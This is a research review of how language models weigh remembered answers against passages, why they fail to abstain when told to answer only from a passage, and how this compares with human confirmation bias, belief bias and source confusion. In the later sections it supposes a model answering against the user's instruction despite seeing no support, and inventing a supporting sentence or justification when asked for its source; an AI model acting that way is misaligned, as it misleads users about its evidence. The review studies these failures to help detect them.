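Jin, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Cutting Off the Head Ends the Conflict*, identified parts of language models that promote remembered answers and other parts that promote answers stated in the prompt. These parts are *attention heads*, which move information from one position in the text to another. The researchers gave models prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. What is the capital of France?" Some heads in the later layers, called *memory heads*, promoted "Paris", while others, called *context heads*, promoted "Rome". Disabling the heads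 that worked against memory raised the use of remembered answers from 49.7% to 93.7%, averaged over eight models. Disabling those that worked against the context raised the use of the stated answer from 50.3% to 88.8%.

If the effects of recall and copying simply add up, an answer that the model knows and the passage mentions gets a boost from each. Suppose that when the model neither knows the answer nor sees it, the chances that it abstains, gives the right name or gives another name are in the ratio 100 to 1 to 10. Suppose also that knowing the answer and seeing it mentioned each multiply the chance of the right name by ten relative to the other two outcomes.

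| | Abstain : right name : other names | Answering rate |
|---|---|---|
| **Neither** | 100 : 1 : 10 | 9.9% |
| **Known only** | 100 : 10 : 10 | 16.7% |
| **Mentioned only** | 100 : 10 : 10 | 16.7% |
| **Both** | 100 : 100 : 10 | 52.4% |

Knowing the answer and seeing it mentioned act independently, yet the answering rate shows an interaction of 29 percentage points between them. The interaction remains in log-odds, where a mention multiplies the odds of answering by 1.8 if the answer is unknown and by 5.5 if it is known. This happens because either cause alone leaves the right name no more likely than the other names combined. But a mention multiplies the odds of giving the right name rather than abstaining by ten, whether or not the model knows the answer. An experiment should therefore record which name the model gives. The odds of giving the right name rather than abstaining would show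 whether knowledge changes the effect of a mention, while the overall answering rate can suggest an interaction that doesn't exist.

An experiment by Jin and colleagues suggests that the effects of recall and copying do not simply add together. When they gave GPT-2 XL both a true and a false sentence about a country's capital, the model chose the remembered answer 97.6% of the time, compared with 59.2% in their main test with only the false sentence. They then blocked the flow of information from different parts of the prompt and found that the model was copying the answer from the true sentence, rather than drawing it from the country's name as it did when recalling it.

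If copying replaces recall, knowledge should matter less once the passage mentions the answer, and interference would be negative. But memory may have guided the model's choice to copy "Paris" and not "Rome". Knowledge would then make a mention more effective, which is interference in the strict sense. Sentence order could also have influenced the choice, since the true sentence came first in the prompt. Repeating the test with countries whose capitals the model doesn't know would show how much of the 97.6% depends on memory.

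Knowledge may also strengthen the effect of a mention through the directions found by Ferrando and colleagues. Steering with the known-name component made the heads that retrieve facts attend more to the name. A passage that mentions Mary Shelley could therefore lead a model to recall facts about her, including that she wrote *Frankenstein*. The model would have no such facts to recall about an unknown author.

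### Later tests of recall and copying

In *ReDeEP*, Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024) studied the two processes in longer replies, using Llama2-7B and a collection of replies in which people had marked statements that the retrieved documents did not support. One score measured how closely the generated words matched the parts of the document that each attention head focused on. Another measured how much each *feed-forward layer*, a part of the model thought to store facts, changed the predicted next word. In replies with unsupported statements, 1,006 of the 1,024 heads scored lower on the first measure, and the later feed-forward layers scored higher on the second.

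This matches the idea that unsupported statements come from memory overriding the document, but the second score counts any change to the prediction, whether or not it comes from a stored fact. Another comparison suggests the opposite. When the model knew the true answer and replied correctly, it used the document more and its feed-forward layers added less than when it didn't know the answer and replied wrongly. Knowledge and correctness both differed, so the comparison cannot show which one mattered. The documents were also accurate and relevant, so the model had no reason to abstain.

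How the two signals combine is also unsettled. Zhao and colleagues (2025), as described in *Probing for Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (Brink, Boer and Ulmer, 2026), found that memory and context travel through largely separate attention circuits and that neither directly suppresses the other. This supports the view that the two signals add together. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) examined conflicts between a model's memorised facts and tentatively suggests that the most strongly activated signal determines the answer. If that also holds between memory and a passage, a mention in the passage would add nothing to an answer the model already recalls strongly.

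Brink and colleagues trained classifiers to tell from a model's activations whether it had taken a name from memory or from the passage. The best reached an F1 score of 0.96 out of 1, while classifiers that saw only the text reached about 0.67. Each training example made only one source available, because the researchers deleted every mention of names the model knew and left names in the passage only if the model did not know them. They therefore left out cases where the model knows the answer and the passage also mentions it. Running their classifier on such cases would show whether the name looks recalled, copied or something in between.

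### Telling the explanations apart

No study described here combined a closed-book test with passages that mention the answer without supporting it. Varying how the Frankenstein passage identifies the traveller would help to distinguish the three accounts. Each version says that someone travelled to Geneva in 1816, and the prompt tells the model to answer only from the passage. The baseline names an invented traveller, "Anna Feldmark". The table gives the predicted abstention compared with that baseline, for a model that knows who wrote *Frankenstein*. The third version refers to Mary Shelley without naming her, through *The Last Man*, another of her novels.

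| Account | "Mary Shelley" | "Lord Byron" | "The author of *The Last Man*" |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Confidence** | Lower, mainly if the model is unsure who wrote *Frankenstein* | No lower | Lower, if the model recognises her and was unsure |
| **Known entity** | Lower | Lower by a similar amount | Lower, if the title is familiar |
| **Recall plus copying** | Lower | About the same | No lower, because there is no name to copy |

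A passage that mentions Lord Byron, a familiar but wrong name, should lower abstention more than one that mentions an invented name only if familiarity is the cause. A model that knows the author gains no confidence from reading about Byron, and an invented name is just as easy to copy. If familiarity only switches off the default of declining, the model should still answer "Mary Shelley" after reading about Byron, whereas copying should sometimes make it answer "Lord Byron". As before, the comparison also needs a novel whose author the model doesn't know.

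With an open model, researchers could also measure the signal along the direction for missing support while the model reads each passage. If the signal is weaker for "Mary Shelley" than for "Lord Byron", and only in models that know the answer, knowing the answer interferes with how the model detects missing support. If the signal is equally strong for both names and the model still answers more often after reading about Shelley, the model correctly detects the missing support but something else leads it to answer.

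## Comparison with confirmation bias and belief bias in people

Kortukov and colleagues explained parametric bias, a model's tendency to keep a wrong remembered answer that the document mentions, as a form of confirmation bias. A failure to abstain can look similar. A model given a passage about Mary Shelley in Geneva may name her as the author of *Frankenstein*, as if the passage confirmed the answer it remembered. But psychologists use "confirmation bias" for several different errors, and two other human errors resemble a failure to abstain more closely.

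### Searching for evidence and interpreting it

*Confirmation Bias* (Nickerson, 1998) defines the term as seeking or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds. *On the failure to eliminate hypotheses in a conceptual task* (Wason, 1960) reports the classic experiment on how people seek evidence. Wason told 29 people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover it by proposing other triples. He told them whether each one fitted. The rule was that the numbers increase, but many people guessed something narrower, such as numbers that go up by two, and tested it with triples like 6, 8, 10. These all fitted, so people grew confident in a wrong rule. Only six people got the rule right at the first attempt.

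Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that such people may just be following a *positive test strategy*, testing cases where they expect a "yes", rather than protecting their guess. Whether this works depends on the rule, and Wason deliberately chose one for which it fails. If the rule had been "consecutive even numbers", someone who guessed "increasing by two" could have tried 1, 3, 5 and learned at once that the guess was wrong. Triples that do not increase by two would never have exposed the mistake.

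A model given a single passage by the user has no other evidence to search for, so only biased interpretation could match the failure to abstain. According to Nickerson, people discount evidence against their beliefs, and they sometimes count evidence as support for a belief even though it is no more likely if the belief is true than if it is false. The sentence about Geneva contains no evidence against Mary Shelley's authorship, so only the second pattern could apply. To a reader with no other knowledge, the sentence is equally likely whether or not she wrote the novel. Its *likelihood ratio*, the probability of the evidence if the belief is true divided by its probability if the belief is false, is therefore 1, and the reader should learn nothing about authorship from it. A model that treated the sentence as support would be showing confirmation bias in the second way Nickerson describes.

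Other parts of Nickerson's account fit less well. He describes the bias as inappropriately strengthening beliefs whose truth is in question, but who wrote *Frankenstein* is not in question. The wrong answers that Kortukov and colleagues studied fit this description better. Nickerson also considers it fundamental that people do this unwittingly, whereas a model might answer from memory even though its activations reflect that the passage doesn't support the answer.

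To test whether a passage that mentions an answer without supporting it raises a model's confidence in that answer, researchers could measure the confidence before and after the model reads the passage. They would need to use facts in which the model starts with only moderate confidence, since its confidence in a well-known fact is already close to the maximum.

### Accepting an argument because its conclusion is true

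People show *belief bias*, the human counterpart of attestation bias, when they accept an invalid argument because they believe its conclusion. In *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983) asked people to judge whether conclusions followed from two premises. In one argument, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true but does not follow, because the premises could still hold if the only addictive things were expensive cigarettes. The table shows how often people accepted each kind of argument.

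| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| **Valid argument** | 89% | 56% |
| **Invalid argument** | 71% | 10% |

Belief raised acceptance by 33 percentage points for valid arguments and 61 for invalid ones. The effect was also larger for invalid arguments in log-odds (about 3.1 compared with 1.8).

This task is closer to the Frankenstein case than Wason's is, because people had all the evidence and only had to judge what followed from it. Belief bias predicts different effects of a mention depending on what causes the bias. Evans and colleagues suggested that people may accept a believable conclusion without much checking and examine the argument only when the conclusion is hard to believe. If a model did this regardless of the text, it would name Mary Shelley as readily after reading about Claire Clairmont as after reading about Shelley herself, and there would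 be no interference. But the model might skip the check only when the passage looks relevant to the answer. A mention would then lower abstention mainly for answers the model knows, which is interference.

The syllogisms cannot show which prediction is right, because the terms in each conclusion always came from the premises. McKenna and colleagues' sentence pairs have the same limitation.

### Forgetting where the knowledge came from

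A person may also know a fact but be wrong about where they learned it. Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay (1993) argue in *Source Monitoring* that people usually infer a memory's source from its qualities, such as how much visual detail it contains, rather than from a stored label recording its origin. A witness can therefore remember a detail from a newspaper report as something they saw at the scene.

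Someone who read the Geneva passage yesterday might similarly misremember it as naming Mary Shelley as the author of *Frankenstein*. A passage about her seems a likelier source for that fact than a passage about Claire Clairmont. A person who never knew who wrote the novel has no memory of the fact to misattribute. Source confusion therefore predicts that knowing the answer will interfere with judging whether the passage states it.

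However, people tend to make these errors when they no longer have the source, while a model still has the passage in its prompt. Brink and colleagues could also tell from a model's activations whether a name came from memory or from the passage, at least when only one of the two was available. Source confusion seems more likely in a long conversation where software has replaced the original document with a summary.

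A follow-up question could help distinguish these errors. Suppose a model has answered "Mary Shelley" and the user asks which sentence in the passage establishes this. If the model confused its sources, it would probably describe or even invent a sentence about her writing the novel. A model with belief bias would probably cite the sentence about Geneva as if it were enough. If the model had ignored the instruction, it could correctly reply that no sentence establishes the answer. Researchers should also ask the question in a new conversation, because a model that has already answered may make up a justification.

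### Two documents that disagree

Xie and colleagues reported strong confirmation bias in models given conflicting documents. Each model wrote the passage supporting its own closed-book answer, and ChatGPT wrote the opposing passages. When GPT-4 received two opposing passages and no supporting ones, its memorisation ratio was 8.9% on PopQA, a set of questions about subjects of varying fame. With one supporting and one opposing passage, the ratio was 65.4%, and it reached about 80% for the most popular subjects.

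Any reader should be more willing to give an answer once a passage supports it, so the rise from 8.9% to 65.4% is not evidence of bias. A better comparison is with the 50% ratio expected from a reader with no preference. Six of the eight models exceeded 50%, but only GPT-4 exceeded it by more than ten points. GPT-4's ratio was still 50.3% when two passages opposed its answer and one supported it. The order of the passages strongly affected the results for some other models. Llama2-7B's ratio was 33.3% when the passage supporting its own answer came first and 82.8% when it came second.

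For seven of the eight models, the two sides also had different authors, because each model had written only the passage that supported its remembered answer. ChatGPT had written both sides, and it showed no preference for its remembered answer with one passage on each side. Its ratio was 43.0% on PopQA and 50.0% on a set of true-or-false questions. With two passages on each side, the ratio rose to 63.3% on PopQA but was 48.9% on the true-or-false set.

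*Blinded by Generated Contexts* (2024) found that models preferred passages written by a language model to passages retrieved from Wikipedia, usually most strongly when they had written the passage themselves. In one test, only the retrieved passage was correct, and neither passage agreed with the model's closed-book answer. GPT-3.5 gave the answer from its own passage 67.8% of the time, the answer from the retrieved passage 12.9% of the time, and its closed-book answer 0.9% of the time. The preference was about as strong as in the full set of questions, so agreement with the closed-book answer was not its main cause. The study attributes the preference to generated passages resembling the question more closely and covering their subject more completely. But a model's own passage reflects what it learned in training, so the test does not rule out every influence of memory.

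Even if a model does prefer the remembered answer, that would not show biased interpretation, which means giving a passage more weight because it agrees with what one believes. If two opposing passages are equally convincing, they cancel out, and a reasonable reader keeps the answer that seemed more likely before reading them. To detect biased interpretation, researchers would have to measure how much each passage changes the model's confidence.

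Another experiment by Xie and colleagues comes closer to measuring abstention. They gave ChatGPT one passage unrelated to the subject of the question and let it choose "Uncertain". It did so 72.0% of the time and gave its remembered answer 9.8% of the time. With three such passages, the rates were 83.5% and 5.9%. The researchers kept only questions that the model answered consistently, so this roughly matches the case in which the model knows the answer but the passage doesn't mention it, although many of the remembered answers were wrong. They did not test passages that mention the remembered answer without supporting it. Llama2-7B, given one unrelated passage, chose "Uncertain" 1.4% of the time and an irrelevant answer 92.4% of the time, so its willingness to answer had little to do with memory.

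### Discovering rules and revising conclusions

In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) adapted Wason's task for eleven models, counting Qwen3 models with and without reasoning separately. Each model received a triple of numbers and had up to 45 turns to find the hidden rule. In each turn it stated a guess, proposed a triple and learned whether the triple fitted the rule. All the models proposed more triples that fitted their current guess than contradicted it. Depending on the model, they found the rule in 6% to 73% of games, and models that proposed more contradicting triples tended to find it more often.

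The researchers then tried two prompts based on methods that help people. In the first, they told the model to propose a triple that was the opposite of the last one in some respect. In the second, they asked it to find two rules, one for the triples that fit and one for those that don't. Jhaveri and colleagues report that such prompts raised success from 42% to 56% on average, but these figures match the averages for the six models that reason before replying. Among the other five, the first prompt raised average success from 19% to 25%, and the second lowered it to 13%.

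Success also depended on more than the tendency to confirm. Qwen3-32B found the rule in 41% of games when it reasoned before replying and 33% when it did not, even though the ratio of contradicting to confirming triples it proposed was lower when it reasoned (0.14 compared with 0.50).

These results concern search, since a plain "yes" or "no" leaves little to interpret. They could apply to models that write their own search queries. In the experiments by Pagadala and colleagues, Qwen3.5's queries included a wrong answer 9 points more often when that answer had appeared earlier in the conversation. Even so, the model retrieved slightly more pages containing the correct answer than it did when the wrong answer had not appeared, which fits Klayman and Ha's point that looking for positive cases is often harmless.

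In *DERELAB*, Sadhu, Shahad and Marino (2026) tested interpretation more directly. They gave models general rules about things with invented names, then revealed further facts one at a time. After each fact, the model had to say whether a hypothesis was true, false or unknown. To measure confirmation bias, they looked at cases where the model had just accepted the hypothesis, and subtracted its accuracy after facts that defeated the hypothesis from its accuracy after facts that supported it.

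This gap was statistically significant in 17 of 19 combinations of model and task. On the task with general rules and exceptions, GPT-5.1 had a gap of 94 points and responded correctly to 3.5% of the defeating facts. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 67 points without reasoning and about one point with it.

The measure does not isolate confirmation bias. After a supporting fact, the correct reply is still "yes", while after a defeating fact the model has to change its answer. A model that ignores the new fact and repeats its last answer would therefore have a gap of 100 points, and so would one that always replies "yes". Cases where the model has rejected the hypothesis and then receives a fact that restores it would help separate these two tendencies. A model that tends to keep its earlier answer should still reply "no", while one that tends to reply "yes" should switch easily. None of the five conditions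 that Sadhu and colleagues analysed covers this case.

Some models seemed to interpret the evidence correctly but did not use it in their answers. GPT-5-mini correctly classified 95.4% of the defeating facts as weakening the hypothesis, yet answered the question about the hypothesis correctly after only 20.3% of them. A model would make a similar mistake if it identified that a passage didn't support an answer but gave the answer anyway. However, the models classified each fact just after answering the question about the hypothesis. When Sadhu and colleagues reversed the order for five other models, most correctly classified far fewer of the defeating facts, and Gemma-4-31B's rate fell from 97.0% to 26.4%. The models may therefore have classified the facts correctly partly because they had just considered the hypothesis.

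All the names in *DERELAB* were invented, so the belief that a model failed to revise was one it had stated earlier in the conversation rather than one it had learned in training.

### An answer remembered and an answer stated

Pagadala and colleagues' experiment helps separate these two kinds of belief. The models had answered every question wrongly closed-book, and the control passages left out that wrong answer. In one condition, the conversation left it out too. In another, an earlier assistant turn contained "The answer is" followed by the wrong answer. In a third, the user claimed to be certain of the wrong answer and asked the model to confirm it. Each model's training and the passages were the same in all three conditions.

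The table shows how many percentage points abstention changed when the conversation asserted the wrong answer.

| Model | Assistant stated it, control passages | User insisted, control passages | Assistant stated it, partial evidence | User insisted, partial evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | −31.9 | −1.5 | −14.3 | +7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-35B | −6.7 | +21.1 | −2.9 | +15.4 |
| gpt-oss-120b | −6.7 | +41.3 | +0.5 | +38.0 |
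| Nemotron-3-Nano | −0.2 | −0.4 | −0.4 | −0.4 |

With control passages and no asserted answer, Gemma abstained on about 71% of the questions, so it often abstained even though it could produce an answer from memory. The confident assistant turn had a much larger effect. With that turn added, Gemma gave the asserted answer on 160 of the 383 questions where it had abstained, and a different wrong answer on 31.

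Nickerson describes a similar pattern in people, who may weigh evidence fairly until they take a position and then start to defend it. But the system prompt told the models to use the information in the conversation, and a confident statement of the answer could count as such information. Gemma may also have copied the only answer stated in the conversation. Neither this experiment nor Kortukov and colleagues' included a comparison with a wrong answer that the model had never given.

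The insisting user had the opposite effect on gpt-oss and Qwen3.5, which abstained much more. A model inclined to confirm its own earlier answer should have abstained less when the user agreed with it. However, the user also asked for confirmation, and if the model replied that it could not confirm the claim, Pagadala and colleagues counted that as an abstention. Because both the speaker and the wording changed, the experiment cannot show which caused the rise. The effect did not depend entirely on poor evidence, because gpt-oss's abstention rate rose from 0.4% to 8.3% even when the passages contained the right answer.

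These abstention results come from an exploratory analysis, and the remembered answers were wrong guesses at very hard questions. Even so, they suggest that researchers testing for interference should ask the closed-book question and the question about the passage in separate conversations. Otherwise, the model's own reply to the closed-book question could change its abstention rate by more than its knowledge does.

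### Whether the model needs to be biased at all

If answers are judged by whether they are true, it is reasonable for a model that assigns a 99% probability to Mary Shelley having written *Frankenstein* to name her. Bias isn't needed to explain that answer, but the model would still be wrong to claim that the passage shows she wrote it.

This accounts for an effect of knowledge, but a model that is already so sure should answer whether or not the passage mentions her. A mention can matter when the model is less certain. Suppose the passage came from a search for the question, and such passages name the right answer 30% of the time and any particular wrong candidate 5% of the time. Seeing a name then multiplies the odds that it is the answer by six.

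| Confidence in the name before reading | Confidence after seeing it mentioned |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5.7% |
| 60% | 90.0% |
| 99% | 99.8% |

Kumaran and colleagues found that GPT-4o was as likely to answer as to abstain when its confidence was about 77%. With that threshold, the mention would change the reply only in the middle row, where the model half remembers the answer. In the top row, the model would abstain either way. A model that weighs the evidence correctly would therefore still show interference.

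Combining a text with background knowledge is usually good reading, and that knowledge can also make the passage itself more informative. Mary Shelley began writing *Frankenstein* near Geneva in the summer of 1816. A reader who remembers where and when the author began the novel, but not who it was, could reasonably take the passage as a clue to the author's identity.

This excuse does not apply when the user explicitly tells the model to answer only if the passage supports the answer. The user is then no longer asking how likely the answer is, so what the model remembers and how search software selects passages are irrelevant. If the model abstains less often when the passage mentions Mary Shelley than when it mentions Lord Byron, it is making an error, even if it has good reason to be confident that the answer is Shelley.

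A model that breaks the instruction may or may not have read the passage in a biased way. "Confirmation bias" would fit if the model counted the sentence about Geneva as evidence that Shelley wrote the novel. "Belief bias" would be more precise if knowing the answer was true led the model to judge that it followed from the passage. If the model recognises that the passage does not settle the question and answers anyway, neither term fits, because it interpreted the evidence correctly but did not follow the instruction.

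Nickerson uses "confirmation bias" for a family of errors, so applying it to all these cases is defensible, but the term explains little about the cause. Klayman and Ha had earlier complained that it meant different things to different investigators. "Interference" is the safer name until experiments identify the cause, because it describes only a pattern in abstention rates. The cause matters in practice because training a model to judge support more accurately could correct a biased reading, but would not help a model that already judges support correctly and does not act on that judgment.
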